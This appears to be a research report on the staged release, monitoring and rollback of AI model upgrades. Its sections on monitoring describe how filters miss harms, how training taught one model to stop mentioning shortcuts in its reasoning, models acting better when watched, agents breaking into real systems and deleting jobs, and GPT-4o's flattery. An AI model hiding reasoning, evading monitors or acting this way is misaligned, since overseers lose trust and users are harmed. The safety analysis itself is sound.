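In the scenario, the fix lets a model work unattended for weeks. A three-day stage ends before any three-week job is finished, so the developer would be judging the new ability by the first three days of work, when it hardly differs from the old one. If agents tend to go wrong in the second week, the developer would not see it in three-day sessions, however many it ran.

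Some harms also appear long after the work is done. An assistant that puts expenses in the wrong category may cause no trouble until the tax return. If a mistake takes 30 days to surface, the developer has to wait those 30 days on top of the three days it needs to gather enough sessions. Competitors may soon copy the product, so a developer could reasonably expect to lose customers by waiting that long.

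#### Harm that needs a trigger

Google's faulty code had been in place for two weeks without running. In the formula, n counts only the sessions in which the harm could have occurred, so n was still zero.

A subtler case came in November 2026, when Microsoft's email, Teams and other office services failed. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, dates the defect to July and reports that the outage affected 74 countries. Microsoft (2026) explains that three conditions had to coincide for the defect to cause the outage: planned maintenance had reduced the number of servers, traffic from Teams had moved to the servers that handle email, and North American use was at its peak. Without the defect, its systems would have coped with all three together.

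Suppose a fault in an AI model needs three independent conditions, such as a market panic, an unusual language and an agent with permission to trade. If each condition holds for one hour in 20, all three coincide for one hour in 8,000, or about once in 11 months. A two-week stage has roughly a 4% chance of including such an hour.

Attackers make problems harder to catch in a staged release because they can choose when to act. Someone who finds wording that makes the upgraded model obey a stranger's instructions gains little by using it while only 1% of agents have the upgrade. They would gain more by waiting for the full release, and the early stage would show no sign of the weakness.

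#### Harm that needs many copies

Two upgraded agents might cause trouble only when they deal with each other, for example by bidding a price up or accepting each other's mistakes. If a stage upgrades 1% of agents and they are paired at random, both sides have the upgrade in one deal out of 10,000. Full release makes such deals 10,000 times as common, while the number of upgraded agents grows only 100 times.

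Other harms come from volume. Imagine an insurer that receives 1,000 appeals a day and has enough staff to handle 1,200. If everyone's assistant became good at writing appeals, it might receive 2,000. During a release stage covering 1% of users, it would receive about ten extra a day, and nobody at the insurer would notice. Each appeal might be reasonable, so checking individual sessions wouldn't reveal the problem either.

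A developer can partly get around this by choosing its 1% in clusters. If it upgraded everybody in one small country, or every agent in a few companies that trade with each other, the upgraded copies would interact and local institutions would have to handle the load. But any harm that was bigger than expected would then be concentrated in that country or those companies.

#### Models that behave better when watched

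A live stage has one advantage over a laboratory test, which is that the requests come from real people, so a model that has learned to recognise the style of safety tests can't use that style to tell that it is being tested. It might still find out if its instructions mention that it is a trial version, and an agent that can browse the web could read about its own rollout.

If a model behaves well because the release is still small, the harm rate p is zero during the stage and rises afterwards. The formula assumes that p stays the same, so even a very long stage would be falsely reassuring. *Beware delaying public deployment* treats this as a serious possibility for AI capable of taking over, which might appear safe until people trusted it. With present models, staged release is more likely to fail because harms are delayed, have rare triggers or depend on volume, none of which requires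 any intention on the model's part.

### From GPT-2 to Mythos

AI developers have staged releases for years, though mostly by choosing who gets a model rather than by gradually increasing the percentage of users who get it. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but published only a version with about a twelfth as many. It feared that people would use the full model, which was harmless by today's standards, to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

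OpenAI was publishing weights, so it couldn't undo any of these stages and had to learn enough from each one before starting the next. It also didn't fully control the timing, because withholding a model only works until someone else builds one like it. In August, two researchers from Brown University published their own model, the same size as the one OpenAI was still withholding.

Anthropic released Mythos in stages as a finished model. Staff began using the first version on 24 February 2026, according to the essay *Beware delaying public deployment*. Selected partners have used Mythos since April to look for security flaws. The public release date is less clear. Dwarkesh Podcast gives June, but the essay, written about four months after staff began using the model, describes it as still unreleased. Both can be right if Anthropic released Mythos to the public at the very end of June.

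The partner stage gave defenders a head start, but it was a poor way to measure misuse. Anthropic picked organisations it trusted, which were very unlikely to misuse the model, so p in the formula was close to zero for this sample. Anthropic could learn from partners how good Mythos was at finding flaws and how often it botched a job, but not what criminals would do with it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out different safeguards for each of the three stages in this sequence. During research, the company contains a model in a closed test environment. When staff start using the model, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and monitors it closely. At public release, the company shifts its emphasis to misuse and misbehaviour at scale. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) adds that training now runs without an internet connection, that a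 job stops automatically if monitoring finds that the model has got online anyway, and that OpenAI can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The 35-second figure applies to research jobs, not to withdrawing an upgrade from ChatGPT.

Some checks come even earlier, during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI wants these documents to become full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, but admits that it has not yet reached that standard. A check at this point could catch a fix like the one that produced reasoning models, since reinforcement learning was central to it. A new scaffold involves no training run, so its first serious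 review would come later, if someone decided it needed one.

The same difficulty affects ratings of what a model can do. OpenAI rated its Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026, the first of its models to reach that level. The rating means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI requires stronger safeguards for such a model.

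Suppose a fix raises an older model, not previously rated critical, to the critical level. A billion people already use the model with the old safeguards, and its rating would be wrong from the moment of the upgrade. The developer would have to repeat the evaluation with the fix in place before switching it on. OpenAI first announced that Astra might reach the critical level, then ran more evaluations before deciding that it did. A developer that ships a fix three days after finding it has no time for a second round of evaluations.

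### Does the law cover an upgrade?

*Beware delaying public deployment* summarises three laws that set duties around the release of powerful models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the authorities, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and protect it from theft and tampering. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. A developer with over $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a report on such a model's catastrophic risks, the developer's evaluations and the role of outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act contains the same requirements and takes effect at the start of 2027.

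SB 53 applies to new models and to substantially modified versions of old ones, but it does not define how much change is substantial. Heavy retraining would probably count. A scaffold leaves the model unchanged, so a developer could argue that it had modified nothing, even if the scaffold suddenly let the model work for weeks. SB 53 also lets a developer publish the report when it releases the model, so the law requires disclosure but does not delay the release.

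The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, fits the scenario better. Developers who sign it agree to update their risk report when a model's abilities change materially, for example through further post-training, new tools or extra computation per answer. Those are the main ways a fix could upgrade an installed model. If the developer makes the change on purpose, it has to finish the assessment before offering the change to customers, which could delay the Thursday release by weeks. But the developer makes the first judgment about whether a change is material, and it would be under great pressure to decide that this one wasn't.

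None of the three laws requires a developer to release an upgrade to a small share of its users first, so a company could comply with all three and still upgrade everyone in one afternoon.

### The dispute over delay

Few people object to staging a release over a few days, but holding a model back for months is more controversial. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues against long delays because a check before public release comes too late if a model with the wrong goals can already pass them on to its successor inside the company. Such a check would also be hard to enforce for a very capable model, since competitors would be pushing for release, the model itself might argue for it, and somebody could steal the weights.

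On this view, delay also widens the gap between internal and public models, besides leaving outsiders less time to study a model. The wider gap gives a few people inside the companies more power. The public also goes without uses that might help, such as safety research by people outside the company. Giving access to selected partners recovers only some of what is lost. The essay argues that delaying Mythos was a mistake because the model posed no significant risk of a global catastrophe.

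The argument for delay is that it would reduce misuse in the short term, which the essay accepts as likely. One strategy is to keep public models permanently behind internal ones, so that defenders always have better tools than attackers. The essay objects that this would be expensive and require great discipline. If the public model later jumped ahead anyway, society would be less prepared than if people had followed each step.

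The right answer may also differ by field. Attackers probably have a greater advantage in biology than in computing, which favours caution. But a developer can make a model refuse dangerous biology questions without hindering many defenders, so it can release the model with less risk. Refusals work less well in cybersecurity, where an attacker and a defender may ask for the same thing.

According to the essay, the biggest drawback of public release may be that other companies can use the model to speed up their own AI research, or train on its answers. The author guesses that the benefits are still larger, but admits to being unsure. One reader replied that the argument really supports delaying development and internal use, which is close to the point in the essay's subtitle.

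This objection is stronger for longer delays. If the length of task that AI can finish doubles every 3.6 months, a four-month delay leaves the public with a model that can finish tasks less than half as long as the newest internal model can. With a three-day stage, the tasks are only about 2% shorter. The essay's argument is therefore a good reason to be wary of long delays, but it gives almost no reason to skip a short stage.

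A long delay also makes the scenario more likely, because everyone gets several months of progress on the same day. The developer could reduce the jump by releasing weaker versions during the delay, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

A head start helps defenders only if they can use it to fix flaws. Almost seven months after Anthropic began sharing Mythos with partners, open-source maintainers had not fixed most of the flaws reported to them, so a four-month delay would have left most of those flaws open. Large software companies can probably do much better because they have staff to write patches. A delay is therefore worth more if the developer also pays people to check and fix the flaws its model finds.

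Developers now tend to use a model for their own research before releasing it to the public. The essay suggests reversing this order for models that can do most of a company's AI research, so that a model has a good record in lower-stakes work before it helps build its successor. For a fix, that would mean upgrading ordinary chat first, then agents with tight spending limits, then agents with wide access, and the developer's own research last. This would be hard for a company to accept commercially, because its customers, and therefore its competitors, would get its best tool before its own researchers did.

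## What monitoring can see in time

A staged release limits harm only if somebody notices it while few people have the upgrade. Tracing the harm to the upgrade can take longer than noticing it.

### Who can watch what

After the Thursday upgrade, signs of trouble could turn up in several places, and different people can see each one.

| Evidence | Developer | Business customer | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
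| Conversations | Those on its own servers, within its privacy rules | Those of its own staff and customers | Only what the developer or a court provides |
| Agents' actions | The commands the model sends, but often not their effects | The effects on its own systems | The effects on government systems, and the results of its own tests |
| Written reasoning | All of it | Often just a summary | What the developer shares for testing |
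| User complaints | Those sent to it or posted in public | Those from its own customers | Those sent to regulators |
| Incidents elsewhere | What customers, researchers and the news report | Its own | What police, hospitals and security agencies report |

If the property manager's agent pays a plumber who doesn't exist, the developer sees a normal-looking payment command, and only the property management firm can find out that nobody fixed the tap.

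When people download a model and run it themselves, the developer sees none of its conversations, actions or reasoning. Whoever runs the copy can see all of these, but if that person is an attacker, nobody else gets any evidence until the attack.

Governments can also look for problems themselves. In late July 2026 Britain's AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI published its findings on 4 August, about a week after the tests. Anthropic's analysis of why the model had done this followed on 23 October, about 12 weeks after the tests.

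### A million false alarms

Nobody can read a billion sessions a day, so a developer needs software to pick out the suspicious ones. Suppose 100 of the billion are harmful, and the software catches 90% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day it would flag 90 harmful sessions and about a million harmless ones.

real alarms = 100 × 0.9 = 90

false alarms ≈ 1 billion × 0.001 = 1 million

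Only about one alarm in 11,000 is real. If a person needs five minutes to check each alarm, the developer needs more than 10,000 full-time reviewers to get through one day's alarms. This is known as the base-rate problem. When what you are looking for is very rare, even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than real ones.

A second filter greatly reduces the number of sessions people must review. It could be a larger AI model that reads each flagged session in full, which would cost too much for all billion sessions. If it has the same error rates as the first filter, it passes on 81 of the 90 harmful sessions and about 1,000 of the million harmless ones. Eleven reviewers could check all of these in a day.

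That calculation assumes the two filters make independent mistakes. But the second filter is probably more likely to flag a harmless session that the first has already flagged. If it flags one in ten of these sessions, it produces 100,000 false alarms and the developer needs about 1,000 reviewers.

| Method | Harmful sessions found per day | False alarms per day | What it costs in time |
|---|---|---|---|
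| One filter | 90, if anyone can find them | 1 million | The backlog grows every day |
| Two independent filters | 81 | 1,000 | The second filter's running time, then up to a day of review |
| Two filters on a 1% sample | 0.8 | 10 | Nearly four days for a 95% chance of finding one |

Anthropic used two filters to search records of model activity in 2026, after finding that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during hacking tests. An outside firm had built the tests and wrongly told Claude that it had no internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company widened its search to about 481 million records. The first filter looked for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million records, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew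 about and no others as serious.

An earlier, quicker search of about 141,000 records had found only three of the four. It left out a set of records that Anthropic didn't know involved internet access.

Anthropic keeps the daily work of monitoring its internal AI use manageable by sampling. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's summary, automated monitors check some kinds of activity in full and only a small fraction of others. A second stage removes false alarms, and about 50 cases a week reach a human researcher. In the worked example, two filters would send reviewers more than 1,000 cases a day.

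### Counting without reading

A developer could also watch whether the number of alarms rises after an upgrade, without reading individual sessions. This doesn't work with one filter, because a daily count of a million alarms varies by chance by about 1,000 (the square root of a million), which would hide 90 extra alarms.

With two filters, the normal count is about 1,000 a day, and chance moves it by about 32. An extra 81 would stand out a little on the first day and very clearly after four days. Real counts vary more, because people use AI differently at weekends or after a big news story. The developer can correct for some of this variation by comparing upgraded users with same-day users of the old model.

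Counting alarms is much less effective when only a small share of users have the upgrade. If 1% have it, their alarms would take 100 days to show a rise as clearly as one day of full release. But those users produce only about 11 alarms a day, which one person can read in an hour. Reading the alarms is therefore better until the upgrade has spread enough for counting to be useful.

Some harms show up only when a monitor looks at many sessions together. A hacker can split an attack into requests that each look innocent. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic has caught several attacks on its customers, made through stolen accounts or keys, only by looking across many requests over time. Partly for this reason, the company is moving toward storing data from its most capable models for 30 days. Customers who had chosen to have no data stored may well object.

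### Clio

Filters look for harms that somebody has thought of in advance. To find out what people are doing with a model more generally, Anthropic built Clio, a system that summarises conversations without showing them to a person. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information could leak from it, describes the main steps:

1. A language model writes down what the user asked for in each chat and leaves out personal details.
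2. Software groups similar requests.
3. The system discards small groups, for example those with fewer than 50 chats, and a model describes the rest.
4. Another model grades each description for privacy, from 1 if it includes something like a name to 5 if it contains only general details.

After an upgrade, an analyst might see a new group of a few thousand chats in which people ask the assistant to recover lost passwords, even if nobody had written a filter for passwords. The analyst could then investigate whether these people are locked out of their own accounts or breaking into other people's.

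Clio's 50-chat minimum for a group protects privacy but also hides rare harms. If a harm occurs 100 times a day and Clio analyzes every chat, it could reach the minimum in half a day. In a 1% sample, it would appear about once a day and take about 50 days to reach the minimum. A harm that looks different each time might never form a group.

*Clio* (2024), the original paper, warns that personal details could survive several steps if the safeguards fail together, and that a summary can reveal something sensitive about a whole community without identifying anyone in it. Anthropic has since used this kind of analysis for its Economic Index reports and, in 2026, extended it from chats to the actions of agents. These studies cover weeks or months of use, so they are more useful to a developer for understanding an upgrade than for early warning.

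### Anthropic's three bugs

In August and early September 2025, many people complained that Claude had become worse. They were right, although the models' weights had not changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the problem to three bugs in the systems that run the models.

The first bug started on 5 August. Anthropic was preparing servers for a much longer context window, and its software mistakenly sent some ordinary requests for the Sonnet 4 model to those servers. At first, this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers made the error far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. Follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server, so some people got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one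 message misrouted.

The second bug came from a wrong setting that Anthropic introduced on some servers on 25 August. It occasionally made the model pick words that were clearly out of place. An answer to a question in English might have a Thai word in the middle, and code could contain obvious errors.

The third bug appeared at almost the same time, in new code for choosing the next word. A model gives every possible next word a probability and then picks from the likely ones. To save time, the chips used a shortcut to find the most likely words, but under certain conditions it gave completely wrong results. A temporary repair from December 2024 had accidentally hidden this flaw until Anthropic removed the repair, thinking the original problem was fixed. Whether the bug appeared depended on what the chip had just been doing and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work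 once and then fail.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from the usual ones. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had persisted and become more frequent. Its safeguards included benchmarks, spot checks, and releasing changes to small groups first. The tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited when engineers could read conversations that users had not reported.

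Having three bugs at once made diagnosis harder, because each caused different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them to that day's traffic change.

Engineers had a fix for the first bug on 4 September, after 30 days. They reversed the second on 2 September, after eight days, and the third on 4 September for one model and 12 September for another. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public incident log, marks the problem as resolved on 17 September. Willison (2025) notes that an earlier fault affected two other models for 56.5 hours.

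Anthropic responded by building tests that better distinguish working systems from broken ones and promising to run quality tests continuously on the systems customers use. A developer switching on a major fix could also avoid making other changes that week, so it has fewer possible causes to investigate.

These bugs made answers worse, which gave users a reason to complain. An upgrade that makes an assistant much more useful but occasionally dangerous would produce fewer complaints, and users may even like the harmful part, as some did with the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. Such a harm could therefore take longer to find than the weeks Anthropic needed for these bugs.

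### Minutes or months

How quickly a company notices a fault depends heavily on whether the fault produces something that a program is already counting.

| Fault | Time to notice | What there was to see |
|---|---|---|
| Google's overloaded Gemini safety filter, February 2026 | 17 minutes | Failed requests, which set off an automatic alarm |
| Anthropic's wrong server setting, August 2025 | About a week | Strange words in some answers |
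| Anthropic's misrouted requests, August 2025 | About three weeks | Worse answers and more complaints |
| Claude's break-in during a test, January 2026 | About seven months | Old records of the test |
| Missing biology filter at Anthropic, from May 2025 | About eleven months | Almost nothing |

In the last case, Anthropic had exempted outside workers who rate its models' answers from a filter against dangerous biology requests. According to ai.rud.is, the exemption covered about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filter also turned off the record of what it would have flagged, so the lack of alarms seemed reassuring. Anthropic later had another model check the conversations it had kept and found no worrying misuse.

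Sometimes the damage is the first sign of a problem. An Anthropic employee whose AI use wasn't monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive group of computers. The agent started other agents, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Anthropic thinks that agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

A developer can respond quickly once it knows about a problem. In April 2026, workers at outside data companies got hold of a key that gave them access to Anthropic's models, including a preview of Mythos, for about two weeks. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out, so responding twice as fast would have shortened those two weeks by at most 45 minutes.

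### When the upgrade blinds the monitor

All these detection times come from monitors the company had set up for the models it was running. A fix changes the model overnight but may leave the monitor unchanged.

For example, a monitor might flag any agent that has worked for more than eight hours, because the old model was usually stuck by then. The upgraded model works for weeks, so its healthy jobs set off the alarm too. If the monitor flags 1% of a billion harmless sessions instead of 0.1%, false alarms rise from one million to ten million. If engineers reduce them by raising the limit to three weeks, the monitor won't flag an agent that gets stuck on its first day until about three weeks later.

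The problem is worse for a model that keeps learning in use. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that a monitor tuned on the released model may flag behaviour the model has since learned to handle correctly, or miss new kinds of failure. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative adds that it would be harder to tell whether the original training or later learning had caused an accident. It suggests logging what the model learns and, eventually, checking inside the network whether the mechanisms that make it refuse harmful requests are still there. These checks could run after every update, but the tools don't exist yet.

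Developers also use AI models as monitors. At Anthropic, Opus models monitor internal activity, while staff heavily use an unreleased model that SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes as more capable than Mythos 5. A weaker monitor can still do useful work, such as noticing that an agent has deleted a backup, but it takes much more skill to find a deliberate flaw in 2,000 lines of clever code.

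Upgrading the monitor with the same fix would close the gap in ability, but the two models could then share a new flaw. A developer could run the old and new monitors side by side for a while and have people review the cases where they disagree. Running both takes more computing power, just when the upgraded model may be using up the spare chips.

### The penalty on written reasoning

Reasoning models often write down what they are about to do, which is unusually helpful for monitoring. For example, a coding agent that can't solve a problem might write that it will cheat to make the tests pass. A monitor can catch this before anyone uses the code.

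Training can damage this source of evidence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google's October 2026 report, describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly also applied to the model's written reasoning. The model could therefore avoid the penalty either by cheating less or by mentioning it less in its reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during the run, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

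If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 1,000 at the start there were 1,260 at the end:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the model mentioned | 888 | 801 |
| Shortcuts it did not mention | 112 | 459 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,260 |

A monitor that read only the reasoning would have reported a 10% improvement while the problem got worse by a quarter. Unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled.

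This was a small run that did not feed into any model Google released, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. The penalty probably caused the effect, because in a similar run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. Google cites the case as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

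An algorithmic fix could unintentionally do the same kind of damage, for instance by rewarding short, tidy reasoning. Developers may also not know how much a model can control what it writes. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is very good at this, but the test that revealed it did not exist when Google released the model. Comparing the reasoning with the finished work is therefore safer than relying on the reasoning alone, although checking the work takes longer.

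### METR's doubts

Outsiders can rarely check how good a company's monitoring is. METR got a partial view when it reviewed Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", mainly because of recent security incidents such as the one in AISI's test.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they credited this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Because of examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version,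 they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

An algorithmic fix removes a limit on what models can do, so the main reason for thinking the risk was low could disappear on the day of the upgrade, while the monitoring stayed the same. Anthropic lists a related worry among the limitations of its report, that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

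The review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact it but removed nothing, and METR says its conclusions did not change. Testing can also improve monitoring. Earlier in 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's system and found several new ones, some of which the company has since fixed.

In November, METR had much more access for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic thought they had not, though with less confidence than before. An agreed threshold doesn't save much time if people can still disagree about whether the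 same models have passed it.

### Deadlines for reporting

A company that detects a serious incident may have to tell a government, which could then warn other companies using the same model. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice all set deadlines:

| Rule | What has happened | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | An incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
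| SB 53 | Any other "critical safety incident" | 15 days |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU code | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code | A death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Some reporting deadlines are short enough to matter even in a sudden upgrade, but every deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident or, under the EU code, learns that its model was involved. If that takes three weeks, as it did with Anthropic's misrouted requests, a developer with a 15-day deadline could legally report 36 days after the harm began.

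Many early signs of trouble also fall outside these rules. California's definition of a critical safety incident centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a thousand small firms could each lose some files without anyone having to report it. Only the developer could notice that all of them had received the same upgrade.

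## What rollback can undo

When a developer learns that an upgrade is doing harm, it can put the old version back. A rollback has four steps:

1. Decide. Someone with the authority chooses to withdraw the upgrade.
2. Switch. Engineers send users' requests to the earlier version again.
3. Confirm. They check that the earlier version is answering everywhere and that the harm has stopped.
4. Repair what remains. Somebody finds and corrects what the upgraded version did while people were using it.

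When a model runs on the developer's own servers, every step before the repairs can take a day or two. The repairs can take months, and the developer's customers do most of that work.

Suppose the property manager's assistant gets the Thursday upgrade and the developer withdraws it the following Tuesday. By then the assistant has booked 60 repairs, a few of them with a plumber who charges double. The rollback restores the old model but doesn't cancel the bookings, so somebody at the firm has to check all 60 to find the bad ones.

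Confirming that a rollback worked can take minutes or weeks. If the upgrade caused a harm in one session in 10 million, the developer needs about 30 million sessions without that harm to be 95% sure that the rate has fallen. At a billion sessions a day, that takes about 43 minutes. But if the harm takes 30 days to surface, as with a misfiled expense, the developer has to wait 30 days to find out.

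### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's standard model and very widely used. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong. The update combined several changes, involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, that had each looked good separately. One of them rewarded the model in training for answers that had earned a thumbs-up from users.

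People sometimes give a thumbs-up because an answer agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The new model praised users too much, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI had three kinds of evidence before the launch. The model did well on most standard tests, but none measured sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. A small group of users tried the model and liked it. Some expert testers, who spend hours talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' feedback and launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

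The user trial had the same flaw as the training because both relied on whether people liked the answers. A model that had learned to win approval was therefore bound to do well in the trial.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the model is behaving badly, and late that night changes its standing instructions to reduce the problem |
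| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version |
| Tuesday 29 April | Free users have the old version back, and paying users are due to follow later that day |

The last row comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). The episode lasted about five days, in a product that 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

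OpenAI decided quickly once it recognised the problem, but the switch took about 24 hours, roughly as long as the original release, because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. Changing the standing instructions was faster because it only altered the text the model reads before each conversation. A developer can use such a change to reduce harm during the slower switch.

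The rollback on Tuesday couldn't reverse what people had already done with the model's encouragement. For example, if someone had resigned in anger on Saturday because ChatGPT called it brave, the rollback wouldn't have given them their job back. Neither of OpenAI's two reports estimates how many people acted on the model's encouragement.

OpenAI promised to block future launches over bad behaviour even when the metrics look good, to test for sycophancy, and to let volunteers try some updates first. It also promised to announce small updates, since it had released this one with little notice. These measures are mostly ways to avoid needing a rollback, and they would not make the next one faster.

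### CrowdStrike's 78 minutes

CrowdStrike sells software that runs on companies' computers and looks for signs of an attack. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company updated this software. New versions of the program went to its own staff first, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Descriptions of new attack methods went out much faster, as data files, and customers had no such choice.

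At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a faulty data file. A bug in the program that checks these files let it through. Staff trusted the checker, and four earlier files of the same kind had worked. When the software on customers' machines loaded the new file, it tried to read beyond the end of the data, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, 78 minutes after releasing it. By then the file had sent more than 8 million Windows computers into a restart loop, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

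In its alert that day, *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024), CrowdStrike told customers that machines that had not crashed needed no action. A computer switched on at 05:30 was safe. But many computers already in the crash loop crashed again before they could download the good file, so a technician had to start each one in a restricted mode and delete the bad file by hand. At 15 minutes per machine, 50 technicians would each need 50 hours to fix 10,000 crashed computers.

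By the evening of 29 July, the number of Windows machines online and running the software was about 99% of what it had been before the update, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). That is close to normal, since the number varies by about 1% from week to week. CrowdStrike withdrew the file within 78 minutes, but its customers took up to 11 days to get nearly all of their machines back. The 99% also counts machines that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines still offline could have been higher than 1%.

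Withdrawing a bad update at its source stops new damage but doesn't repair damage already done. A hosted AI model is easier to roll back because it runs on the developer's servers, so customers don't have to install the fix. But an agent makes changes on customers' systems. If an upgraded agent changed a company's network settings and cut off its own access, the restored older model couldn't get in to change them back. A technician would have to do it, as happened with the computers disabled by CrowdStrike's faulty update in July 2024.

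### What stays behind

| What remains | Example | What can be done |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | A payment to the wrong plumber, or an email to 500 tenants | The bank may recover the money, but nobody can make the tenants forget the email |
| Code and data | A payroll program with a hidden error | Someone has to find the error, fix it and correct the past payslips |
| Memories and learned updates | A saved note that repairs under $200 need no check | The firm can restore an earlier copy of the memory, but loses later notes that were useful |
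| Copied outputs | A rival's collection of the upgraded model's answers | Very little |
| Knowledge of the method | Other developers know that the fix works, and perhaps how | Nothing |
| Downloaded weights | A copy on a stranger's computer | Nothing |

The amount of repair work depends on how long the upgrade was live. In the earlier example of a million agents, the upgraded model used a password or similar shortcut 1,000 times a day. Over five days that makes 5,000 incidents, perhaps each at a different firm, and most of these firms would not know to look for one. The developer could help by telling each customer which of its sessions ran on the upgraded version.

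Code and saved memories can keep doing harm after the rollback. The payroll program goes on miscalculating wages every month, whichever model the firm now uses. The property manager's assistant, back on its older model, may read the note about small repairs and stop checking them, although the older model would never have written such a note. A developer that sees new incidents after a rollback could wrongly conclude that the upgrade wasn't the cause.

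A rollback can remove an ability from one company's products, but someone else could still rebuild part of the upgrade from copied outputs. The s1 model learned from only 1,000 of Gemini's worked answers, and a user could collect that many from an upgraded model in a day. Even without the answers, competitors benefit from knowing that a method works, as DeepSeek showed when it matched OpenAI's first reasoning model within months.

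### Which copies a developer can call back

The table covers only the model itself. Even where a developer can withdraw a model completely, its effects remain.

| Where the model runs | Recall | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Chat apps, search and office assistants | Full | The company that runs them sends requests to the older model |
| Programming interface, floating alias | Full | The developer points the alias back |
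| Programming interface, pinned version | Partial | The developer can switch the version off, but a customer's software may fail until someone changes the model's name in it |
| On a phone | Partial | The owner has to install another update, and the phone has to be online |
| Open-weight model on a hosting company's servers | Partial | Each hosting company decides for itself |
| Open-weight model on the user's own computer | None | The developer has no control over the copy |

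After publishing a model's weights, a developer can ask websites to remove them and hosting companies to stop running the model. This makes new copies harder to get but doesn't delete existing ones. A licence can forbid dangerous uses, but a criminal will ignore it. The developer therefore has to finish its safety work before it publishes the weights.

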